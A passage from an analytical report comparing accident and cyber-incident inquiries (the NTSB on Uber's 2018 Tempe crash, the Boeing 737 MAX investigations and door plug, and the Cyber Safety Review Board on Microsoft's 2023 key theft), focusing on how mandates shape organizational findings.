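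The parts of the organization were poorly connected. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers on the road. The unit therefore knew about the hazard, but its software didn't include jaywalking among a pedestrian's possible goals. A safety division might have noticed this mismatch, and also that three separate decisions, about Volvo's brakes, Uber's brakes and the second operator, all increased reliance on the same person.

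Arizona did not check any of this. It required a written statement from companies testing cars with nobody inside, but Uber always had someone inside, so it submitted nothing. California required a permit. Pennsylvania had no guidance when Uber tested there before the crash, and officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced the guidance they published in July 2018. That guidance called for either a second operator or extra training for a single operator in tests above 25 mph.

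### The order of the causes

The NTSB's statement of probable cause has three parts, in this order:

1. The probable cause was the operator's failure "to monitor the driving environment and the operation of the automated driving system". The explanation was that her personal phone had "visually distracted" her "throughout the trip".
2. Contributing to the crash were Uber's "inadequate safety risk assessment procedures", its "ineffective oversight of vehicle operators" and its lack of adequate ways to deal with operators' "automation complacency". The board called these "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture".
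3. Further factors were the impaired pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and the Arizona Department of Transportation's "insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing".

Automation complacency is a decline in how well people monitor an automated system, usually because the system rarely fails. Safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organization treats risk and bad news.

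In James Reason's terms, the board put the active failure first and the latent conditions second, so a quick reader will conclude that a distracted driver caused the crash and that Uber made it more likely. The evidence doesn't require that order. An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, but Volvo's braking system probably would have too if it had been switched on. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. If the test for a cause is whether the crash would have happened without it, Uber's decision to switch off that system seems to belong first about as much as the operator's inattention does.

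A better argument for putting the operator first among the causes is that her phone was streaming the show before the car reached a public road, so this was not a momentary lapse on a dull drive. The board called her longest glance deliberate. But it also called her long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and cited decades of research showing that people are very poor at watching for rare failures in an automated system. If that is right, a company that relies on operators working alone and unsupervised should expect some of them to stop watching. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, and the board did not say in its statement how much weight each deserves.

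In a concurring statement, Vice Chairman Bruce Landsberg argued that Uber's managers had also become complacent, dropping the second person partly because everything was going so well. The unit's record offered some reassurance, since in 33 of its 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. NASA had been similarly reassured by shuttles that returned safely.

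The order had little effect on the remedies. All six recommendations went to organizations: two to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle standards, two to Arizona, one to an association of state motor vehicle officials, and one to Uber. The board asked NHTSA to require companies testing automated cars to submit safety reports, and to evaluate those reports. It told Uber to finish building a system for managing safety risks, work the company expected to last until 2024. After Challenger, remedies tended to cover only the causes the Rogers Commission had named. In the Tempe case, being named as contributors was enough for Uber and Arizona to receive recommendations.

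The NTSB's format also allows the board to list an organization's failures first. In its statement on the 2024 door plug accident, the board included Boeing's failure to train, guide and oversee its workers in the probable cause, and it could have written the Tempe statement the same way.

The NTSB's finding about Uber is also less thorough than the Columbia board's finding about NASA. The NTSB inferred a poor safety culture from missing plans, staff and checks, and then gave that culture as the reason for several of those gaps, which is slightly circular. None of its 19 findings explains why Uber wanted more cars on the road, whether the unit had a deadline, or who decided that one operator was enough. The Columbia board answered questions like these with NASA's slides and emails about Node 2. The NTSB had the power to ask for such documents, so a lack of legal authority can't explain the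 missing answers.

### Uber's account and the criminal cases

Uber published its own safety report on November 2, 2018, a year before the NTSB adopted its findings. The report was a voluntary self-assessment, which NHTSA encouraged developers to write, and it described Uber's plan for testing safely. NHTSA's guidance listed 12 topics, including cybersecurity, data recording and how a car should behave after a crash. None of the topics covered the causes of a company's past crashes, so the report wasn't a postmortem. A company can use this kind of report to announce a new safety department without saying whether the lack of one contributed to a death.

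Uber examined itself more closely in an internal review and an external one it commissioned, both of which made recommendations about the organization as well as the software. The external reviewers advised Uber to make unannounced checks on operators, appoint senior managers for operational safety and training, and set up a formal safety management system. By December 2018 the company had created a separate safety department, gone back to two people per car, and installed cameras that sounded a chime when an operator looked away for several seconds. Uber officials also acknowledged that they had underestimated how hard the operators' job was, according to Streetsblog.

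Reviewers chosen by Uber recommended many of the right organizational fixes well before the NTSB published its report. This suggests that a review doesn't have to be independent to find causes beyond the software. This evidence is limited, though, because NTSB investigators were telling Uber about safety problems as they found them, and some of the changes may have come from those conversations. The NTSB's report added a public finding that Uber's organizational failings had contributed to Herzberg's death. It also criticized Arizona and NHTSA, which a company that needs permission to test has little reason to do.

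In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney in Arizona found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to a lesser charge, endangerment, in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The outcome matches the order in which the board's statement listed the causes, but that order cannot explain the decision about Uber, which came eight months before the NTSB's vote.

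The operator's case also shows a limit to the law's protection. Section 1154 keeps the NTSB's report out of lawsuits for damages, but that clause does not mention criminal trials. The operator had told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash. The NTSB published both statements, along with the records that contradicted them, months before the indictment. The police already had the streaming records, so publication may not have made much difference to her. Still, a witness in her position had no promise of confidentiality like the one the Columbia board gave its witnesses.

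### Relying on the company's engineers

The obvious weakness of the party system is that the company under investigation often understands the failed product better than anyone else, and may be facing lawsuits over it. At Tempe, the second-by-second record of how the software classified Herzberg came from Uber, which prepared a playback of the data at the NTSB's request. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against separate Volvo recorders, but they could not check the software's classifications the same way, because those recorders covered only the car's motion and safety equipment.

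The simulations raise the same concern, since Volvo had a commercial interest in showing that its brakes would have worked. Its simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the SUV was traveling slightly faster than the 43 mph limit given for the system's pedestrian detection. But the NTSB also had results from Thatcham Research, a British testing organization that recreated the crash on a closed course at the correct speed with a dummy pushing a bicycle. A standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially. Uber reported that, in its own simulation, its updated software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact and prevented the crash. The NTSB attributed this result to Uber but cited no outside test of the new software.

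The board defends the party system as a way for a small agency to borrow expertise it could not keep on staff. Its workload supports this argument, since it had 416 employees in September 2025 and takes on more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year. As another safeguard, its own investigators lead the groups and write the analysis. This seems to have worked reasonably well at Tempe, where the board included two of the participating organizations, Uber and the Arizona Department of Transportation, in its statement of probable cause.

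That defense is stronger for organizational findings than for technical ones. Interviews and company records could show that the unit had no safety plan and that supervisors rarely watched the videos, so investigators didn't need Uber's engineers to tell them. Software is harder to check from outside, and the board told Congress in its 2027 budget request that automation and artificial intelligence had created "new investigative challenges".

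Section 1134, which Congress last amended in 2024, now lets the board require companies to hand over recorded data, the information needed to interpret it, and design data for the board's own "physics-based simulations". Those simulations can show whether a car could have stopped in time. But investigators would probably have to run the car's program itself to find out why it took a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

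## The Boeing 737 MAX inquiries, 2018 to 2025

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months of each other, in October 2018 and March 2019, for much the same technical reason. Accident investigators, a panel of aviation regulators, a congressional committee and federal prosecutors all examined the crashes, and they named different causes. Much of the difference came from their mandates, the legal instruments that define what an investigator may examine, compel and publish. The effect of a mandate is easier to see here than in the Tempe crash, where the NTSB conducted the only full accident investigation.

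Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, grounded the 737 MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

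*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) explains that the aircraft's engines were larger than those on the previous 737 and sat in a different place, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabilizer, an adjustable surface at the tail. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A sensor on each side of the fuselage measured that angle, but MCAS used only one. On both flights, that sensor gave false readings. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one, while the pilots fought to raise it.

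In a near miss the day before the Lion Air crash, the same faulty sensor caused MCAS to force the same aircraft's nose down on a flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, riding in the spare cockpit seat, told the crew to flip two switches that cut power to the stabilizer, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but didn't mention using the switches, so the next crew did not know that they had saved the flight.

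| Inquiry | Main question | How it got evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian and Ethiopian accident investigations | Why did the aircraft crash, and how can others avoid it? | Flight recorders, wreckage, airline records, and help from Boeing and foreign agencies |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review | Did the FAA certify the flight controls properly? | Documents and briefings from the FAA and Boeing |
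| House transportation committee | How did Boeing design the aircraft, and why did the FAA approve it? | Requests for records, hearings, interviews and whistleblowers, with subpoena power in reserve |
| Justice Department | Did anyone commit a crime that prosecutors could prove? | Criminal investigation, including grand jury subpoenas |

### Two accident reports and a dispute about pilots

The country where a crash happens investigates it under an annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation. The purpose is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Other countries can appoint representatives, as Australia did after the Lion Air crash, according to the ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*.

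Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report in October 2019 and listed nine contributing factors. According to extracts reproduced by World of Aviation, the committee defined a contributing factor as an action, omission, event or condition whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. It listed the factors chronologically and said that the order did not indicate their importance, which avoided the ranking problem that the NTSB's Tempe statement had raised.

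The Indonesian list begins with Boeing's mistaken assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction, includes MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the lack of information about MCAS in pilots' manuals, and ends with the crew's difficulty in managing the emergency. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that a Florida repair shop had also miscalibrated the sensor while refurbishing it, and that nobody caught the error after a mechanic installed the sensor. The FAA revoked the shop's certificate on the day the Indonesian report came out. In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) summarized the report as identifying Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required other failures.

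Several of these factors are decisions rather than broken parts, but they are not organizational causes. The Indonesian committee found that Boeing assumed too much about pilots, but it did not explain why Boeing's engineers and managers found the assumption convenient. To do so, it would have needed the company's emails and contracts, and it had no power to subpoena a company based in Chicago.

Ethiopia's investigators took a narrower view in their final report, published in December 2022. They attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS after false sensor readings, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB, which had taken part because Boeing designed the aircraft in the United States, agreed that MCAS belonged in the probable cause. But it wanted the statement to include the crew's handling of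 the emergency, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The Ethiopians left the American comments out of their report, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. France's investigation bureau, which had extracted the flight recorder data, also published comments faulting the report for saying too little about the crew.

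The agencies also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators suspected an electrical fault dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the Americans and the French thought a bird had struck the sensor's vane. In a second set of comments, the NTSB (2023) objected to several more of the Ethiopian findings.

In AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*, Jeff Guzzetti, a former FAA and NTSB investigator, said that the Ethiopians seemed to be trying to hide "clear deficiencies by the flight crew and the airline", though he accepted that Boeing was responsible for the accidents. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor whose sister died on the flight, feared that the dispute would cast doubt on the primary cause of the accidents.

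The Ethiopian investigators were independent of Boeing but not clearly independent of Ethiopian Airlines, because they worked within the transport ministry and the government owns the airline. The NTSB could be suspected of favoring Boeing, an American company, but in September 2019 it had criticized the assumption that pilots would respond correctly while facing many alerts at once. The American and French agencies were probably right that a full account had to include the crew, because the earlier Lion Air flight had survived the same malfunction. But that flight had a third pilot to help, and an aircraft maker has to expect that some crews will not have one.

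### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to people outside the agency, and the FAA has delegated some of it for more than 50 years. The usual argument for delegation is that a manufacturer's engineers know its products best and the FAA has too few staff to check everything. Under a program it established in 2005, the FAA authorizes a whole company, and a unit of the company's employees determines whether its designs meet the rules. At Boeing, these employees were called authorized representatives. They represented the FAA, but Boeing paid and supervised them.

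The FAA intended to delegate well-understood or low-risk work and keep new or safety-critical designs for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

After the second crash, the FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel reported in October 2019, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quoted many of its findings. The FAA office overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, 24 of them engineers, to oversee about 1,500 authorized representatives at Boeing. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. Boeing's internal procedures also made it hard for these representatives to raise concerns directly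 with the FAA.

The FAA commissioned this review and was its main subject, yet the review found serious organizational weaknesses there. One reason may be that the panel's foreign members worked for agencies that relied on FAA certificates when admitting American aircraft, so they had a strong interest in knowing whether those certificates were sound. But the panel was asked to examine certification rather than the causes of the crashes, and Boeing's commercial decisions were largely outside its scope.

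### The House committee on costs and schedules

The House committee began its investigation within days of the second crash and published its findings in September 2020. It held five public hearings, conducted two dozen official interviews and received an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Whistleblowers supplied some of the most useful evidence. The FAA was less cooperative than Boeing in producing records. Boeing handed over nearly 550,000 pages, while the FAA provided about 42,000, slowly and without saying how much remained.

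The committee concluded that design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots and "management failures" at Boeing and the FAA all helped cause the crashes. It called the crashes the "horrific culmination" of Boeing's technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Like the Columbia board, it treated the organizations' conduct as a cause in its own right. *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) described the committee's report as the most scathing account up to then.

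Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo, and managers wanted to finish the 737 MAX quickly and cheaply. One industry analyst estimated that putting new engines on the existing 737 would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the program, called it an "excitement generator" but agreed that it also reminded staff of the schedule. In 2012, to save money, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from a set of repeat tests on the aircraft's electronics. After the first flight in 2016, it gave the chief project engineer, Michael Teal, restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

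Like NASA's countdown screen saver, the clock is evidence of pressure, but not evidence that the pressure affected the work, which here was the design of MCAS. It is unclear whether the missing test hours would have exposed the flaw.

The evidence about pilot training is better. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the new one without practicing in a simulator, and Teal told the committee that this was a "design objective". Under a contract signed in 2011, Boeing also had to take at least $1 million off each 737 MAX it delivered to Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement would have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

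In June 2013, Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS. According to the minutes, calling it "a new function" might bring "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system. An authorized representative agreed. The same year, managers rejected a backup measure of airspeed, partly because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2017, the month the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote about a simulator requirement, "Boeing will not allow that to happen."

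This pressure was more about cost than schedule, but it also affected what people reported. The committee could not document every step from the contract to the crashes. It did show that Boeing had a financial reason to make MCAS look minor, and that employees discussed doing so years before anyone flew it.

A whistleblower also gave the committee the results of a November 2016 Boeing survey of its authorized representatives. More than 520 took part. Of those who responded, 39 percent had felt "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried that speaking up about it could have consequences for them. Of the 39 percent, 80 percent said they had experienced it more than once. In their comments, respondents blamed heavy workloads, the schedule, and the confusion of serving the FAA while advising Boeing as its experts.

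At a hearing in October 2019, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emphasized that 97 percent of respondents to the same survey understood how to report undue pressure. The survey also found that 90 percent felt comfortable raising it with their managers. These figures are consistent with the reports of pressure, since people can know the procedure and still come under pressure. The survey is limited as evidence about MCAS. Its respondents worked on all of Boeing's programs and numbered roughly a third of the representatives Boeing had in 2019, and those with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Even so, some 200 people whose job was to protect the public's interest reported pressure, and Boeing knew this almost two years before the first crash.

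### What Boeing did not disclose

The committee accused Boeing of a "culture of concealment". Its main example was a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, its customers or their pilots, although at least four authorized representatives, Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf, knew about the test.

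On March 30, 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabilizer further at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove mention of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether anyone at Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with the request to the FAA.

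Boeing also knew about a broken alert. The 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software error disabled the alert on more than 80 percent of the fleet. Boeing identified the problem in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. It kept delivering aircraft, and in 2018 it gave Lion Air a manual describing the alert as if it worked.

"Concealment" describes Boeing's handling of the alert better than its handling of the 2012 test result. The FAA had approved the alert as part of the design, so Boeing had to deliver it in working order. The committee acknowledged that Boeing was not required to give the FAA the test result, so withholding it was not necessarily a violation.

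Authorized representatives should have closed these gaps. The committee documented four cases in which representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests, and acknowledged that not all four broke the rules. In 2015 one representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 another, or possibly the same one, raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation. Colleagues dismissed the concerns, and nobody passed them to the FAA. This is a more specific criticism of delegation than the staffing figures, because the representatives recognized the risk and the FAA still wasn't told.

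Lines of authority were also weak at the top. Teal approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had needed more than 10 seconds. He said he had relied on the program's engineers, but he did not supervise any of them. He told the committee, "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me."

The committee was nearly as critical of the FAA. Agency managers had sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favor, over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the Boeing 787's lightning protection. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. An internal FAA review, drafted in February 2019, found that Boeing had complied with every regulation. The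 committee took the two crashes of an aircraft that met the rules as proof that the rules were inadequate.

### The answers from Republicans and Boeing

The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report alone. Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican, accepted that the FAA could improve its certification process, but responded that Congress should base any reforms on experts' recommendations and not on "a partisan investigative report". In 2019 he had argued that pilots trained in the United States would have handled the malfunction. Daniel Carey, who led the union of American Airlines pilots, told the committee that this kind of claim was "presumptuous and not supported by fact".

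Graves had a point about authorship, because the majority chose what to emphasize and its tone is often prosecutorial. But the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and survey, and the expert panel the FAA convened had reached similar conclusions about delegation.

Boeing's explanation changed over time. In November 2018, a month after the first crash, Boeing said in a statement that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The statement focused on the Lion Air aircraft's repairs and its pilots' actions, and did not mention MCAS. In January 2019, Boeing told the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual were still valid.

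After the second crash, Boeing's directors set up a special committee to review how the company designed and built aircraft. It recommended a permanent safety committee of the board, a new product safety organization and a wider system for anonymous reports. Engineers across the company would report to the chief engineer. These remedies addressed organizational causes, including the odd reporting arrangement that Teal had described. But Boeing presented them as improvements and didn't say which failures had made them necessary.

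Boeing was still reluctant to admit fault when the House committee asked what it had learned from the crashes. It replied that it had relied on "well-accepted, industry-wide assumptions" about pilots, which had "proved not to be accurate". The committee pointed out that the 2012 test had given Boeing its own reason to doubt them. Boeing was facing lawsuits and a criminal investigation, so announcing a new safety committee was less risky than explaining why it had needed one. In September 2020, the company did refer to "the mistakes we have made" in its response to the House committee's findings. But Leverkuhn had told the House committee's staff a few months earlier that he considered the development of the 737 MAX a success.

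### A crime by two technical pilots

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiracy to defraud the United States, and agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions for three years. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of it was compensation to airlines, $500 million was for the families of the dead, and $243.6 million was a criminal penalty.

Boeing's admissions concern two of its technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA group that decided how much training pilots need. In November 2016, the two pilots learned that MCAS could now operate at much lower speeds than they had told the group, but they did not correct the record. As a result, the group left MCAS out of its training report, and U.S. airlines' manuals did not mention it.

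The prosecutors stated that the misconduct was not pervasive at Boeing and that senior management had not facilitated it. They added that other Boeing employees had told a different part of the FAA about the change. These statements were about the deception, not the crashes, but a reader could easily take them to mean that Boeing's management was not to blame. The House committee's records show a much longer history, in which avoiding simulator training was an aim of the whole program and Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for helping to achieve it.

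The fraud charge explains much of this difference. To prove fraud, prosecutors must show that someone intentionally misled someone else. The technical pilots' communications with the FAA fit that description, but a contract that penalized training and a chief engineer who supervised no engineers did not. A prosecutor who knew about all three might still have brought charges only over the communications.

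A grand jury then indicted Mark Forkner, the former chief technical pilot, in October 2021. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A jury acquitted him in March 2022, and prosecutors never charged the second pilot. Later that year, in the case against Boeing, the same judge, Reed O'Connor, ruled that the 346 people on the two flights would not have died without the company's conspiracy. He was deciding whether their families had rights as relatives of crime victims, and no trial had tested the evidence against Boeing.

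In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to maintain an adequate program to prevent fraud. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. The department then settled for more than $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and spending on safety and compliance. O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge in November 2025. The criminal proceedings had lasted nearly five years without a conviction, and Boeing had negotiated the official account of the crime.

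### The door plug

By then another 737 MAX had failed in flight. On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of the side of Alaska Airlines flight 1282 minutes after the plane left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines have an emergency exit. All 177 people on board survived, and eight had minor injuries.

The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had removed them in September 2023 so that others could repair nearby rivets. Nobody made the required record of the removal, so no inspector knew to check the plug when workers closed it. Only one of the 24 people on the door team had opened such a plug before, and that person was on vacation. Investigators could not establish who had done the work.

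In June 2025 the NTSB adopted a probable cause that named Boeing's failure to give factory staff adequate training, guidance and oversight, and did not blame those workers. It listed the FAA's ineffective surveillance and audits as a contributing factor. Boeing's procedure for removing parts had had problems for years, and the FAA had not made sure that Boeing fixed them.

The House committee had received a warning about the same factory. Ed Pierson, a senior manager at Renton, wrote to the head of the 737 program in June 2018 that exhausted employees under schedule pressure were "deliberately or unconsciously circumventing established processes". He asked Boeing to pause the production line. Pierson said his superior answered that the military might do that, but "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing kept increasing production. It slowed the line only after the second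 crash and stopped it in January 2020, when about 400 undelivered aircraft were in storage.

The committee took Pierson's evidence as a sign that Boeing put production ahead of safety, but it found nothing linking the factory's problems to either crash. That was a fair conclusion about the crashes, but it may have left the factory with too little attention, because the reforms that followed focused on design and certification.

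Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly, and it dropped its opposition to simulator training for pilots. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that required manufacturers to disclose more safety information, gave the FAA a say in who could act as an authorized representative, and prohibited managers from interfering with the representatives' work. An expert panel created by that law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganization had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for retaliation against the representatives. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees viewed the company's safety culture differently.

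After the door plug accident, the FAA limited Boeing's 737 MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In October 2025 it raised the limit to 42, the same rate Boeing had cut production to after the Ethiopian crash.

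## The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft, 2023 to 2025

Air crash investigators can collect wreckage and read flight recorders, but after a break-in at a cloud company, most of the evidence is in the company's own systems, and the company is usually the first to publish an explanation. Microsoft published its explanation in September 2023, after hackers had read the email of senior US officials. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported that Microsoft had no evidence for the central claim in its explanation and that its security culture was inadequate.

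In May and June 2023, a group linked to the Chinese government got into email accounts at 22 organizations and more than 500 personal accounts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns. The hackers used a stolen signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to confirm users' identities. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The department's security staff noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft.

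### Microsoft's explanation and its correction

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 6, 2023) traced the loss of the key to a software crash in April 2021. The crash produced a snapshot of the failed program's memory, called a crash dump. A flaw let the key into the snapshot, Microsoft's scans missed it, and the snapshot ended up on a network connected to the internet. The hackers later took over the account of an engineer who had access to the snapshot. Microsoft wrote that it had corrected the flaw and improved the scans, and that its technical investigation "has concluded".

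Microsoft had no logs of the theft, so it called this route "the most probable mechanism". But that caveat covered only the last step, and Microsoft presented the key's presence in the snapshot as a finding of its investigation. The trade press also treated it as a finding. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* reported that the key had reached the engineers' network through several Microsoft errors, and later added a note about the correction.

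Microsoft had worked out that the key could technically have leaked through a snapshot, but it had not found a snapshot containing it. Its teams had started with 46 hypotheses, including insider theft and a quantum computer that could break encryption, and still did not know which was right.

Microsoft realized soon after publishing the post that it was inaccurate, and told the board so in November 2023. But it considered the errors "not material" and left the post unchanged. When the board asked in writing about a correction, Microsoft replied that explaining its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice, and that it would decide once its investigation was complete. The board kept asking, and on March 5, 2024, Microsoft promised an update in the "near future". It published an addendum a week later.

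| Subject | Post of September 2023 | Addendum of March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The key | In a crash dump from April 2021 | No crash dump found that contained it |
| The software flaw | Let the key into the dump | Affected only whether the dump could leave the secure network |
| Moving the dump | Consistent with standard practice | Not prohibited at the time, so possible |
| The investigation | Concluded | Continuing |

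The board credited its own "repeated questioning" for the correction. The dates are consistent with this, and Microsoft's stated reason for waiting doesn't explain the timing, because the investigation was still unfinished when it published the addendum. Microsoft did not mention the board in the addendum and described the correction as part of its commitment to transparency. It also kept its "leading hypothesis" that the key had leaked through operational errors. A companion Microsoft post, updated in August 2024, still included the September 2023 note that the company had "completed" its investigation of the key.

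The board rejected the claim that the errors were immaterial. A company that doesn't know how it lost a key can't know whether it has fixed the problem, and Microsoft's customers were using the post to judge their own risk. Three of the four improvements listed in the post dealt with keys leaking through snapshots, but Microsoft could not show that this had happened. The post also did not explain why a key from 2016 still worked in 2023, a question that led the board to turn from the software to Microsoft's management.

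### Avoidable errors and a security culture

Companies replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working. Microsoft had automated this for business accounts, but its staff replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand and infrequently. In 2021, after a major outage linked to the manual process, Microsoft stopped replacing the consumer keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but did not, and it had no system to alert staff to old keys.

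Microsoft understandably paused a process that had just caused trouble, but two years later it still had neither an automated replacement nor an alert. The board called this a troubling example of how the company weighed security.

A consumer key should not have opened government mailboxes. In 2018 Microsoft introduced a shared service for consumer and business applications, but it did not update its code libraries to check which kind of key an application was accepting. The mail system's developers assumed that the libraries did this. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would have been useless by 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its keys, and that the hackers could not have used it to read government mail if the mail system had checked what kind of key it was.

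Microsoft also charged extra for the detailed logs that revealed the theft. The State Department had bought them and written its own alerts. The Commerce Department had not bought the logs, and Microsoft could not supply the missing records afterward because it had never collected them. The extra charge was a business decision, not a software fault, and the board recommended that cloud companies stop selling such logs as an extra.

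The board's comparison with other cloud companies is important because it is easy to list errors after a theft. Google had linked the same hackers to a 2009 attack on its own systems, and had since rebuilt how it verified users and automated key replacement where possible. Amazon and Oracle had different protections. Each technical safeguard the board recommended was already in use at one or more major providers. This is good evidence that Microsoft could have done better, although the board relied on Microsoft's competitors to describe their own security.

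The board concluded that Microsoft's decisions pointed to a corporate culture that "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". Its seven grounds are not equally strong. The avoidable errors and the comparison with competitors are direct evidence. Microsoft's delay in correcting the post is evidence of how the company handled bad news, but it came after the theft and could not have caused it. The board also cited Microsoft's failure to notice a compromised laptop at a company it bought in 2020. Microsoft suspected that the compromise had led to the loss of the key but had no direct evidence. Another ground was a Russian intrusion outside the scope of the board's review. The last ground, the importance of Microsoft's products to national security and the economy, is a reason to expect more of the company but not evidence about its culture.

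The finding is also less well documented than the Columbia board's. Like the NTSB in the Uber case, the Cyber Safety Review Board inferred a culture from a series of decisions. It warned against letting "financial or other go-to-market factors" undermine security, but it did not quote a budget, schedule or internal email showing that this had happened, or identify who had stopped the replacement of keys. Outsiders can check little of the evidence, because many of the footnotes read only "Anonymized" or "Microsoft, Board Meeting".

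The board also did not issue the kind of formal statement of cause that the NTSB issues. But Rob Joyce, who represented the National Security Agency on the board, called the decisions that gave security too low a priority "a root cause" in his post *Cyber Safety Review Board*, published on his website (Joyce, 2024).

The board's recommendations matched its diagnosis. It asked Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a plan for security reforms with specific dates, and to hold senior managers accountable for carrying it out. It also suggested that Microsoft delay new features until security had substantially improved. The board quoted a 2002 email in which Bill Gates told all staff that when features and security conflict, "we need to choose security".

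Microsoft had announced a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, the same month it told the board that its post was inaccurate. Joyce wrote that he had seen the company make a significant effort to improve. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue the board had raised. Microsoft had given only a technical explanation in its own post, but it was willing to accept an organizational finding from outsiders.

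### Investigating without subpoena power

President Biden ordered the board's creation in May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through software made by SolarWinds. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. The Federal Register's *Notice of the Establishment of the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2022) allowed the secretary of homeland security to extend the board every two years.

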